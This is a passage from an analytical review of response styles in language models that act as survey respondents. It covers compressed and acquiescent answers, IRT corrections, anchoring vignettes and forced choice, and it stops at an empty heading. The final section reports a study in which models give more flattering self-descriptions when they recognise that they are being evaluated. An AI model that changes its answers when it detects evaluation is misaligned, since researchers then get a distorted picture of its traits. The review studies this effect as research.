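### A habit or a cautious guess?

Models' answers to the same item also vary too little from person to person. In the median model, the standard deviation across people was 0.55 times the human value on the performance items and 0.47 times on the engagement items.

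Thirty of the employees rated the item "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Eight answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4, for a mean of 2.07. GPT-5.4-mini, which played these people up to 20 times each, answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its mean of 1.99 is close to theirs, but its answers show almost none of the differences between people. The model's answers stayed close to the average for this item, whereas a respondent with a midpoint habit would have answered 3.

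This suggests an explanation that has little to do with response styles. The model has to guess how a stranger would answer, and if the profile contains little useful information, its best guess for everyone is close to the average. To measure how well the profiles predict answers, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's follow-up audit of October 2026, *Probable but Not Valid*, fitted a regression to the profiles and answers of the 163 employees outside the sample of 100. Its forecasts of each person's answers were only 1.0% better than assuming that everyone's answers follow the overall frequencies.

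A regression fitted to real answers has no response style. Yet when the two researchers rounded its forecasts to one answer per item, the answers matched the human distributions worse than the median language model's did (0.64 against 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match). When they drew answers at random from the same forecasts, the match rose to 0.99. So a good part of the compression may be what any cautious predictor would produce when limited to a single answer.

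Some models do spread their answers, but even a sample with a realistic spread can be wrong about who holds which view. On "I don't like changes", the answers that models gave for a person correlated at only 0.05 on average with that person's real answer. They correlated at −0.72 with the profile's rating of how relevant recent changes were to the person, compared with −0.14 in the full human sample. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points, and its answers varied more between people than the real answers did, but the two correlated at −0.10.

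### Compressed answers that look more reliable

In 79% of comparisons between a model and the human sample on a subscale, Cronbach's alpha was higher for the model, with a median difference of 0.05. *Plausible but Not Valid* attributes this to the compression itself, on the grounds that less variable answers leave less room for disagreement between items. That can't be the whole explanation. For items with similar variances, alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

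$$\alpha \approx \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

If a model moved every answer halfway toward the item's average, neither the correlations nor Cronbach's alpha would change. Alpha rises only if the variation specific to single items shrinks more than the variation the items share.

In a rough estimate from the follow-up audit's figures, the variance shared between items in a subscale is about 60% lower for models that write their answers as text than for people, and the item-specific variance is nearly 80% lower. The median subscale alpha is 0.88 for these models and 0.81 for people. For a subscale of six items, about the average length here, these alphas imply average correlations between items of about 0.55 and 0.42. The median model's standard deviation on an item is 0.54 of the human one, so its variance is about 0.29 of the human variance. The estimate uses the correlations to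 split each variance into shared and item-specific parts.

Compression alone isn't enough to raise alpha above the human value. GPT-5.4-mini's answers are among the most compressed, with only 0.28 of the human spread, but their median alpha is 0.72, below the human value.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model reads the profile as one overall direction, such as "hardworking", and answers every related item accordingly. This fits their other results. In the average model, 67% of subscale pairs failed a standard check of whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in people. A researcher who used synthetic answers to try out a new questionnaire would overestimate its reliability and might also conclude that its subscales were redundant.

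### What it costs

One test of synthetic data is whether a statistical model fitted to it works on real people. The August audit fitted a regression predicting job performance from attitudes and engagement to each model's synthetic employees, then tested it on 30% of the real employees. The same regression fitted to the other 70% of the real employees explained 28% of the variance in performance (R² = 0.28), while those fitted to synthetic employees had an average R² of −0.14. R² was negative for 20 of the 37 models, which means their predictions were worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Four models matched the human result: Qwen 3.7 Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.7.

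Compression doesn't seem to be the main reason. If the predictors and the outcome shrink equally, the regression slopes stay the same. Compression and negative R² are also only loosely related in the audit's tables. R² was negative for 9 of the 20 models that kept the most within-respondent spread and for 11 of the other 17. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-mini, attitudes and performance correlate at 0.75, twice the human figure of 0.37, so the regression gives attitudes far too much weight. The test is also noisy, since it uses one split of the human sample and about 100 synthetic employees per model.

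The audit's overall measure is a similarity score from 0 to 1 that combines the distributions of answers, the correlations between items and three other properties. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A statistical generator, fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees and given no profiles, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. In the follow-up, a second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 when scored against those 100 people alone, and eight models did better. With samples this small, the score can identify poor synthetic data but can't rank the best models against people.

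### Asking for more spread

To get models to use the ends of the scale, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried two changes to the prompt on six models, each playing the same 100 people. In the first, they told the model to use the whole scale, including its extremes, to vary as a real person would, and not to be too agreeable or consistent. In the second, they showed it the complete answers of three real employees who were not among the 100.

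| | Spread within a respondent | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers | Shift toward agreement (human SD) | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.19 | 27% | 21% | 0 | |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.82 | 4% | 37% | +0.21 | 0.664 |
| Instruction added | 0.99 | 10% | 32% | +0.33 | 0.682 |
| Three real examples added | 0.81 | 4% | 38% | +0.18 | 0.658 |

The instruction closed almost half of the gap in spread and about a quarter of the gap in endpoint use. Agreement rose slightly despite the instruction's warning against it, and the correlations between items did not move closer to the human pattern. The examples had almost no effect.

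The August audit concludes that the gap is structural and doesn't come from the prompt. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one instruction and one set of three examples, and the instruction's result is partly evidence against it, since a few words changed the spread a lot. The experiment does show that it is easier to widen the spread of a model's answers than to make the answers better. A model can follow an instruction to vary its answers without correctly identifying which people should be at the ends of the scale.

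Averaging the answers of all 37 models produced a sample that scored 0.56, lower than any individual model, because averaging removes still more of the differences between people. Newer models showed no sign of improvement. In the follow-up, 11 models released after the first audit had a median item spread of 0.46 of the human value, compared with 0.56 for 36 older ones, though the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers suspect that developers' training favours moderate answers, but they did not test this.

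### Models that return probabilities

When a model has to choose one answer, that answer could hide a wide spread of probability across the scale. Decision models make it possible to check, because they return a probability for every point of each rating scale. These language models, offered through a common interface since autumn 2026, read a description and a list of questions but write no text. For one employee and the item "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a model called Jev 1.13 gave the five answers from "never" to "always" probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1%. The expected score is 3.15, which rounds to 3.

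*Probable but Not Valid* used the same 100 profiles to test 14 decision models and 47 models that write their answers. With rounded scores, the decision models also used the ends of the scale less than people did. They chose an endpoint for at most 19.6% of items, compared with 27.0% for people and 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and several almost never chose one.

In every model, the probabilities behind those scores, averaged over the 100 people, match the human distributions far better than the rounded answers do. Much of the compression therefore arises when an analyst reduces a distribution to one number. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities restores the spread but weakens the correlations between items, by more than half in seven of the 14 models, so an analyst using these models has to choose between realistic distributions and more realistic correlations. The correlations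 weaken because a person who is enthusiastic on one item tends to be enthusiastic on the next, and drawing each answer independently loses most of that pattern.

### Agreement, misreading and a pull to the middle

Some decision models show very large shifts toward agreement. The index averages the shift on forward-keyed items and the shift on reverse-keyed items, so examining each separately helps explain the large values. Figures are in human standard deviations of the index, and positive numbers mean more agreement than people show.

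| | Overall shift | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Kev 4B | +1.57 | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Median of 47 text-writing models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 |

(The medians in the last row come from each column separately, so they don't average exactly.)

Solar Decide Flash agrees much more than people do with both forward-keyed and reversed statements, as acquiescence predicts. Microsoft-Decision-1 has the second-largest shift, but the likeliest explanation is that it reads many reversed statements as if they were positive. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" is 3.86, while the human average is 1.86. A pull toward the middle could not raise the average past 3, and a general tendency to agree would also have raised its answers to forward-keyed statements. Misread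 items explained little of the bias that Meyer and colleagues found, but here they account for most of the apparent acquiescence in several models.

The last row shows why a small overall shift can be misleading. The typical text-writing model agrees less than people do with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones, and the two shifts nearly cancel. Compression should produce this pattern in a sample that likes change. People in such a sample mostly agree with statements in favour of change and reject statements against it, so pulling answers to the middle lowers agreement with the former and raises agreement with the latter. But a model that imagined employees as less keen on change would produce the same pattern, and the index can't distinguish the two explanations.

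The index is easy to get wrong. The first published version of the August audit subtracted the reverse-keyed mean from the forward-keyed mean instead of averaging the two, so it measured how consistently a model treats opposite statements. The error has since been corrected.

### Why opposite statements get opposite answers here

Within each of the 31 models that played the same people repeatedly, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, at −0.52 on average. Across models in their default state, the two kinds of item correlated positively. These results are compatible because the respondents are the people being played in the first case and the models themselves in the second.

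Each respondent in the default-state data is a separate model with its own bias, whereas the respondents in the audit are personas played by one model. A bias that all the personas share doesn't change the correlation, as explained earlier. But the profiles create plenty of trait variance, because models treat a single field, such as the relevance of change, as a strong clue to a person's attitudes. This trait variance makes the correlation negative.

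*Plausible but Not Valid* treats the negative correlation as the sign of a faithful respondent. It shows that a model usually distinguishes a statement from its opposite when it moves from one persona to another, but says nothing about the model's own level of agreement. (Nor is −0.52 directly comparable with the human correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 quoted earlier, which are between averages over many items.)

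### A respondent with no opinions

Response styles can also distort a comparison when they belong to the people. For *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Maria-Louisa Wightman, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each and without any persona, and took each model's most frequent answer. They then compared these with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For a person's answer $a_p$ and a model's answer $a_m$ on a question with $R$ options, the alignment score is

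$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

averaged over the questions. Now take the study's midpoint model, the artificial respondent that always picks the centre. On a five-point question, someone who answers 2 or 4 is one step away and scores 0.8, while someone who answers 1 or 5 scores 0.6.

A model that answers at random also matches moderate answers best. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the expected distance between a uniformly random answer and a person's answer $x$ is

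$$\frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{4} + \left(x - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

which is smallest at the centre and twice as large at either end.

The midpoint model matches some social groups better than others. Wightman and her colleagues conclude that this pattern doesn't explain their main findings, such as better alignment with richer and more educated people, though it may contribute for some groups. Any contribution would matter because the differences between groups are small. The largest gap within a category, between Protestants and Muslims, is 0.051 on the alignment score.

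The same arithmetic affects the ranking of models. Wightman and her colleagues are inconsistent about which models tend toward middle answers. They name Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 in the main text, but Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 in the appendix. These three have the highest overall alignment scores of the ten, between 0.70 and 0.75, while GPT-5.5 has 0.58. A middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, so some of their lead may come from giving middle answers. The study doesn't report the midpoint model's overall score, which would show how much.

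Subtracting the midpoint model's score from each group's result would correct for style but also remove real convictions, such as strong agreement that gay people should be free to live as they wish. A group's deviation from this baseline is therefore at most an upper limit on the effect of style.

### Models answering as themselves

The European study is also the best available evidence here on models in their default state, but it is limited. Some models favoured middle answers more than others, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large clearly tended to match people less well the more extreme those people's answers were. The study doesn't report what share of a model's answers fall at the midpoint or the ends, or compare those shares with people's. A middle answer to a political question may also be a way of declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8% of the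 time, and a model reluctant to take sides could well choose the middle when it does reply.

The middling trait estimates in Meyer and colleagues' study don't show that models avoid the ends of the scale, since a model that answers 5 to everything also gets a middling estimate. The compression in the two audits may not apply to self-descriptions either, because a model describing itself isn't guessing about a stranger.

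The evidence lacks a count of endpoint and midpoint answers from default-state models on many unrelated items that a large human sample has also answered. The 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used would be a reasonable place to start, since they already have both model and human answers to it.

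## Can reverse-worded items and statistical style models recover a model's traits?

Survey researchers remove a response style either by designing the questionnaire so that the style cancels out or by estimating the style and subtracting it. Both methods require assumptions about the respondents that are easier to defend for a few thousand people than for a few dozen language models.

### Balanced keying

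The simplest correction is to reverse half the items, so that a tendency to agree cancels out once the answers are recoded and averaged. It cancels exactly only if it is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this assumption improbable, partly because reversed items often contain a negation, which may change how readily people agree.

In people, the correction still works well for total scores. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* concludes that equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items control acquiescence in each scale's score. This balance doesn't correct analyses of single items, where adding a factor for acquiescence substantially improved the model's fit. Uncorrected acquiescence can hide a trait. In Brazilian students' answers to the *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional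 Skills*, the uncorrected data showed a factor that looked like acquiescence instead of Amity, one of the intended trait domains.

In language models, balanced keying removed the bias but left little evidence of a trait. Meyer and colleagues studied 56 models and found that answers to different items on balanced measures were almost uncorrelated on average. This doesn't quite prove that no trait remains, because a long scale can produce a reliable score from very weak correlations. With 60 items per trait, as in the 300-item inventory, an average correlation of 0.04 is enough for a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70.

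### What misread reversals do to the estimates

A common objection to reverse-keyed items is that language models misread them. Suppose a model has trait $\theta$ and bias $b$ on a scale with midpoint $m$, and it reads a share $q$ of the reversed items as if they were forward-keyed. The half-difference and half-sum of its forward and reverse means then give

$$\hat\theta - m = (1-q)(\theta - m) \qquad\qquad \hat b = b + q(\theta - m)$$

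When a model misreads reverse-worded items, part of its trait is counted as bias. If a model has no bias and a trait one point above the midpoint, but misses the reversal in 30% of these items, it would appear to have a trait 0.7 points above the midpoint and a bias of +0.3.

Such misreading could in principle explain the positive correlations between forward and reverse means that Meyer and colleagues found. But if the models had no bias and misread items at a rate unrelated to their traits, they would have to misread more than half of the reversed items for the correlation to turn positive. The correlations also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only reversed items without a negation, and the same pattern appears on an impulsiveness questionnaire where only one of the 30 items has an explicit negation.

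At least one model seems to misread many reverse-worded items. In *Probable but Not Valid*, recoding Microsoft-Decision-1's answers to these items moved them further from people's answers, when it should have brought them closer.

Misreading can therefore ruin a particular model's scores even though it doesn't explain the general pattern. A researcher can estimate $q$ directly by adding negated statements with known answers, such as "Paris is not in France", and discard models that often get them wrong.

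### Centring answers on the respondent's own mean

Ipsatizing means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each of their answers. It needs no reversed items, which makes it popular with value questionnaires, where every item describes something a person might care about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) applies it to both language models and human respondents, centring each profile across ten values to remove acquiescence.

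Centring assumes that respondents don't really differ in their average. If a model answers 4 on each of ten forward-keyed items measuring one trait, its mean is 4 and every centred answer is 0. The result is the same whether the model is high on the trait and has no habit of agreeing, or is average on the trait and agrees with everything, so centring removes real differences in the trait along with the habit.

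The loss depends on the keying. For a questionnaire on a single trait, with a proportion $p$ of the items reversed, the trait score after centring and recoding is

$$4p(1-p)\,(\theta - m)$$

Centring removes the bias for every value of $p$. It preserves the whole trait when half the items are reversed, 64% of it when a fifth are reversed, and none of it when no items are reversed. Centring is therefore harmless only on balanced questionnaires, where it is unnecessary because ordinary scoring already cancels the bias.

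With ten values instead of one trait, centring preserves the differences between the values. A centred profile can show that a model rates benevolence above power, but not whether either value is stronger in that model than in another.

### Stretching compressed answers

Centring corrects the level of the answers but not their spread. An obvious correction for spread is to multiply each answer's deviation from the persona's mean. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the answers within one persona had an average standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for people's answers. Multiplying the deviations by 1.19/0.79, or about 1.5, makes the two averages equal. For a persona with a mean of 3.2, answers of 2 and 4 would become 1.4 and 4.4.

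Stretching the answers adds no information. Their order and their correlations within the persona stay the same, and two items that both received a 2 still have equal scores, even if the real employee gave one a 1 and the other a 3. Stretching also multiplies any error in the original answers by 1.5.

The same holds for differences between people on a single item, where the cost is easy to estimate. Measure everything in human standard deviations and suppose that the model gets the average right. If its answers have spread $s$ and correlate at $r$ with people's real answers, the mean squared error is

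$$s^2 + 1 - 2rs$$

*Probable but Not Valid* reports that when models write their answers as text, the median spread on an item is 0.54 times the human spread, and the average correlation with the person's real answer is between 0.10 and 0.20. With $r = 0.15$, the error is 1.13. Stretching the answers to the human spread raises the error by about 50%, to 1.70.

The error is smallest when $s = r$, at a spread of only 0.15, so these compressed answers already vary too much as guesses about individuals. The audit found the same thing using a different method. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed the decision models' forecasts for each person with other people's answer frequencies, the best mixtures gave the language model a weight of only 5% to 25%. Stretching the answers may still be reasonable for someone who only needs a sample with a realistic spread, but it makes the individual answers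 less accurate.

### A random intercept for acquiescence

Instead of subtracting a respondent's mean, a researcher can estimate acquiescence as a factor of its own. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, tested a method that does this within exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many items. In the notation used so far, respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

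$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \sum_f \lambda_{jf}\,\eta_{if} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the item's average, $\eta_{if}$ is the respondent's position on trait $f$, and $\lambda_{jf}$ is how strongly the item reflects that trait. The random intercept $\alpha_i$ shifts all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, whichever way the items are keyed. The method assumes that $\alpha_i$ is unrelated to the traits. This assumption is doubtful even for people, since *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles* found acquiescence strongly related to several traits.

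Aichholzer applied it to two Big Five questionnaires in a random sample of the German population. The intercept explained only 2.8% of the variance in one and 7.5% in the other, but removing it made the five expected traits easier to see. On an index where 1 means that every item reflects only its intended trait, the first questionnaire improved from 0.78 to 0.84 and the second from 0.73 to 0.90. Not every questionnaire benefits. In *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, acquiescence explained 4% of the variance in a job performance scale, and controlling for it didn't improve the fit.

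Two studies of language models use the same idea in a simpler form. Meyer and colleagues' bias term is a random intercept, which they estimate by averaging instead of by factor analysis. Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings includes a constant offset for each of its ten models. Neither study had to estimate a separate $\lambda$ for every item, which would hardly be possible with so few respondents. Standard factor analysis needs more respondents than items. Aichholzer had 2,411 people for 60 items, while Meyer and colleagues had 56 models for 300 items.

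The method also needs reverse-keyed items, as *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* points out. If all the items are forward-keyed, the trait shifts every answer in the same direction, as response style does, and the intercept absorbs the trait.

### Adding an extreme or midpoint dimension

A random intercept can't represent a preference for the middle or the ends of the scale, because such a preference raises some answers and lowers others. Item response theory (IRT) can, because it models the probability of each answer category. Henninger (2019), in *Psychometric modeling as a tool to investigate heterogeneous response scale use*, reviews a family of IRT models that give each style its own dimension. In slightly simplified notation,

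$$P(x_{ij} = k) = \frac{\exp(s_k\theta_i + w_k\eta_i - c_{jk})}{\sum_h \exp(s_h\theta_i + w_h\eta_i - c_{jh})}$$

The trait $\theta_i$ has weights $s = (0,1,2,3,4)$ on a five-point item, so a higher trait favors higher answers. The researcher chooses the weights $w$ for the style $\eta_i$: $(1,0,0,0,1)$ for extreme responding, $(0,0,1,0,0)$ for midpoint responding or $(0,0,0,1,1)$ for acquiescence. The item parameters $c_{jk}$ set how popular each category is. Raising a respondent's extreme style by 1 multiplies the odds of an endpoint against any of the middle three answers by $e$, about 2.7.

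Henninger illustrates the correction with 2,112 people who answered a scale on their need for structure. The 20% of people with the lowest extreme response style never chose an endpoint, while the 20% with the highest chose endpoints most often. The correction moves trait estimates toward the middle for people who favor endpoints and away from the middle for people who avoid them.

Extreme responding is common enough in people to make correcting for it worth considering. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, fitted response-style models to attitude scales from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students, and found individual differences in extreme responding almost everywhere. They cite a study in which omitting the correction reduced the explained variance from 69.5% to 53.5%.

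But the correction often changes little. In *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, it changed people's trait estimates slightly when the same items measured both style and trait, but the style dimension then reflected only habits specific to that scale. When a separate, varied set of items measured style, the estimates hardly changed. Pargent (2017), in *Detection, Avoidance, and Compensation*, found no effect of extreme responding on how well scales predicted outside criteria. Instructions designed to offset each person's style didn't help either.

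No published study seems to fit a dimension for extreme or midpoint responding to language models' answers. The nearest is *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), which fits a five-dimensional IRT model to seven-point ratings by personas, but all five dimensions are personality traits. Meyer and colleagues mention extreme and midpoint tendencies as possible additions to their framework and warn that estimating them would demand more of the questionnaire.

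### Splitting an answer into decisions

An IRT tree treats a rating as a series of yes/no decisions. For a five-point item, the tree that Lucci, Stone and colleagues, in *How Can We use Mixture, Multi-Process, and Other Multi-dimensional Item Response Theory*, describe first asks whether the respondent takes the midpoint. If not, it asks whether the respondent agrees, and then whether the answer is extreme. The researcher recodes each rating accordingly:

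| Answer | Midpoint? | Agrees? | Extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | | |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |

Each decision has its own IRT model, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a respondent chooses the midpoint 20% of the time, agrees in 70% of the remaining cases, and chooses the endpoint in 30% of those agreements, the probability of a 5 is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 17%. A stronger midpoint habit makes the other four answers rarer but leaves the ratio of agreement to disagreement at 70 to 30. This separation is attractive for compressed answers, because their direction may still be informative when their intensity isn't.

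*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) stresses that an extreme style is defined differently in trees than in the multidimensional models above. Suppose someone gives the four answers of a four-point item with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%, so that they agree 80% of the time. Raising their extreme style by 1 in the multidimensional model multiplies the weights of both end answers by 2.7. The upper end had more weight to begin with, so total agreement rises to 84%. In the tree it stays at 80%, because the style affects only how strongly the person agrees or disagrees. Trees generally fit the PISA data better, but Lucci and colleagues, who compared five kinds of model on the answers of 11,407 German-speaking adults, recommend a multidimensional model.

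The tree's weak point is the last decision, because people choose the end of a scale both out of habit and because they feel strongly. *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* shows by simulation that a tree which attributes extreme answers to style alone will count part of the trait as style when traits are skewed or shifted to one side of the scale. That could easily happen with language models, since developers train nearly all of them to be helpful and polite. If a model chose 5 on every item about kindness because of that training, such a tree would record a strong extreme style.

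*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) comes closest to using a tree on language models. It first models whether a language model refuses to answer a political item, then models the answers given. This separates avoidance from opinion, which is useful because language models often decline political questions, but it doesn't separate an answer's direction from its intensity.

### What the data must contain

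These statistical models work only if the data make it possible to distinguish trait from style. For acquiescence, that requires both items where agreement indicates more of the trait and items where it indicates less.

Measuring extreme responding requires items on many unrelated topics, because endpoint choices on a single scale can also reflect the trait it measures. On the German scale for openness to feelings, Lucci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between people's total scores and how often they chose an endpoint. Someone who used only that scale could hardly tell an extreme responder from an emotionally open person. On the anxiety scale, the correlation was 0.15.

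The last requirement is many independent respondents who differ in style. Schoenmakers and colleagues kept only PISA datasets with at least 1,000 respondents, and *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* (Hung-Yu Huang, 2016) found in simulations that large samples and long tests improve the estimates. A panel of 56 models is far smaller, and it includes several sizes of the same model family. If those models chose endpoints in 5% of their answers, as the personas in the Lithuanian audit did, each item would have about three endpoint answers from the whole panel, too few to estimate how popular that item's endpoints are.

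Running one language model many times, or under many personas, doesn't solve the problem. If the style $\eta$ is the same in every run, the term $w_k\eta$ in the formula is a constant, and the analysis can't separate it from the item parameters $c_{jk}$. A model that avoids the ends of the scale in every persona would look like an unbiased respondent answering items whose end options are unpopular. Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that in people, too, an extreme style is detectable only as a difference between respondents, because there is no natural neutral level.

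One way around this would be to estimate the item parameters from a large human sample and hold them fixed. A single language model's 300 answers might then be enough to estimate both its trait and its response style, relative to people. This assumes that the items work the same way for language models as for people, and the persona data suggest otherwise. *Probable but Not Valid* compares the factor structure of models' answers with that of the human sample on an index where 0.85 is the usual minimum for a fair match. The median text-writing model scored 0.82 and none of the 14 decision models reached 0.85, while the 100 real people's answers scored 0.97.

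### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes measure how each respondent uses the scale by having everyone rate the same fictional people. Each self-rating is then interpreted relative to that respondent's vignette ratings. The best-known human example, published by Gary King and colleagues in 2004, concerned how much say people felt they had in government. Respondents in China rated their own say higher than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings.

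For a questionnaire on worrying, one vignette might describe Ana, who checks the lock once and sleeps well, and another Ben, who lies awake most nights. Three invented language models give themselves the same rating:

| | Rating of Ana | Rating of Ben | Rating of itself | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 5 | 4 | Between Ana and Ben |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 4 | Level with Ana |
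| Model C | 4 | 4 | 4 | Unknown |

Vignettes don't need reversed items or a large sample, since each respondent's self-ratings are compared with its own ratings of the vignettes. If a respondent gives everything the same rating, the result is visibly uninformative rather than misleading. Vignettes can also correct for a narrow use of the scale, as long as the respondent still rates different cases differently.

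None of the model studies described so far used vignettes. The method assumes that all respondents understand the vignettes the same way, which is plausible for well-written ones, and that each respondent uses the scale the same way for itself as for others. The second assumption is a serious obstacle for language models, because a developer can train a model to describe itself as calm, or to deny having feelings, without changing how it describes Ana. The bias that Meyer and colleagues measured was also less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within either, so a habit measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

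### Reversing the labels on half the items

Writing good reversed items takes a lot of work, and for some traits it is barely possible. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose keeping the statements as they are and reversing the answer labels on half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree". Nobody had tested this when they proposed it in June 2026. They had tried reversing the labels on all items at once, which did not help because a preference for high numbers then looks like disagreement instead of agreement.

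Whether the half-and-half version works depends on what the bias is attached to. Suppose a language model has a trait 0.5 above the midpoint of a five-point scale, a pull of 0.3 toward agreement, and a separate pull of 0.4 toward high numbers. After recoding so that 5 always means "strongly agree", its average answers would be:

| | Normal labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 3.4 |
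| Reverse-keyed items | 3.2 | 2.4 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items provides just the top row. Averaging that row cancels the preference for high numbers but not the pull toward agreement (acquiescence), so the average is 3.8 and the trait looks like 0.8 instead of 0.5. Label reversal can therefore replace reversed items only if the model has no acquiescence. With all four cells, half the difference between the rows gives the trait (0.5), half the difference between the columns gives the number preference (0.4), and the overall average minus 3 gives the acquiescence (0.3).

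I would therefore use both reversals, which are easy to combine. A person may not notice when the labels are reversed halfway through a questionnaire, but a model that gets each item in a new conversation has no earlier labels to confuse it. A model could still misread the reversed labels, which would distort the estimates much as misread negations do. For the open models, Meyer and colleagues' runs with normal and reversed labels may already contain much of the data for a first test.

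### Free text instead of a number

A more radical change is to let the language model answer in its own words and have a separate procedure turn the text into a rating. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tests a procedure that uses embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Each point on the scale has an anchor statement, such as "It was okay. Nothing special" for a 3. The procedure measures how similar the answer is to each of the five anchors, converts the similarities into probabilities, and rounds the average rating they give.

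The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on how the anchors are worded. On 17 pilot texts, it gave the expected rating 53% of the time with stiff survey phrases such as "I am somewhat satisfied" and 82% of the time with everyday language. On a larger set of 69 human-written answers, it was right 67% of the time, or 77% with a different embedding model. When asked directly to rate the same texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%.

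Vera Pichardo argues that the embedding procedure is valuable because it is independent, whereas a language model that rates its own text may share the text's biases. In a test of this, Claude Haiku wrote 345 answers, each aimed at a particular rating, and then rated them. Its errors had a variance of 0.21, against 0.87 for the embedding procedure. The study calls this "variance compression", but the lower variance is in the errors, not the ratings, and smaller errors are an advantage. Haiku rated its texts 0.23 points too low on average, while the embedding procedure was nearly unbiased (+0.08). Even with that bias included, Haiku's mean squared error was 0.27, against 0.88 for the embedding procedure. GPT-4o's errors on the same texts were similar to Haiku's, so there is little sign that rating one's own text causes additional error.

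However, free text can produce more realistic distributions. Vera Pichardo describes earlier work by Maier and colleagues on 57 consumer surveys with 9,300 human responses. The embedding procedure matched the human distributions better than a model's ratings of its own text did.

Free text removes any preference for a particular number or position, because the model never sees the numbered options. The model can still agree with every item in words or hedge every answer, and a faithful procedure would rate those hedged answers 3. The embedding procedure also biases ratings toward the middle of the scale. To find out whether free text recovers a trait, a researcher would have to collect text answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and check whether models that accept one kind reject the other. Vera Pichardo's experiment can't show this, because its texts were written to match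 a target rating, not to express the model's own view.

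## Does forced choice stop models from giving the flattering answer?

A respondent that agrees with "I am kind" and rejects "I am cruel" looks consistent whether it is kind or only gives the answers that make a good impression. Balanced keying therefore can't remove socially desirable responding from the trait estimate, as Meyer and colleagues also point out.

In a forced-choice format, the respondent says which of two equally flattering statements is more accurate, instead of judging each statement separately.

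### More statements per prompt, more flattering scores

Models can give flattering answers even when nobody has asked them to make a good impression. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new conversation, and varied the number of statements per batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 statements at once instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its scores on all five traits moved toward the desirable end, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. When models saw ten statements instead of one, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

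Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that they are being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five random items. When GPT-4 saw only one statement per prompt, telling it that it was taking a personality survey shifted its scores about as much as showing it five statements at once. That supports their explanation but doesn't establish which scores are undistorted. With one statement per prompt, most of GPT-4's averages were close to the midpoint, so part of the shift may be a move from noncommittal answers to committed ones.

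Rewording every statement as a negation cut GPT-4's shift toward flattering answers from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence can't explain the whole shift. The drop also doesn't prove that acquiescence caused the part that disappeared, because a model that misreads a share $q$ of negated statements shows only $1-2q$ of its true shift. Misreading about a quarter of them would halve it. The models tested are now several generations old, and the study matters mainly because it showed that reversed items don't eliminate the shift.

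### Building pairs of equally flattering statements

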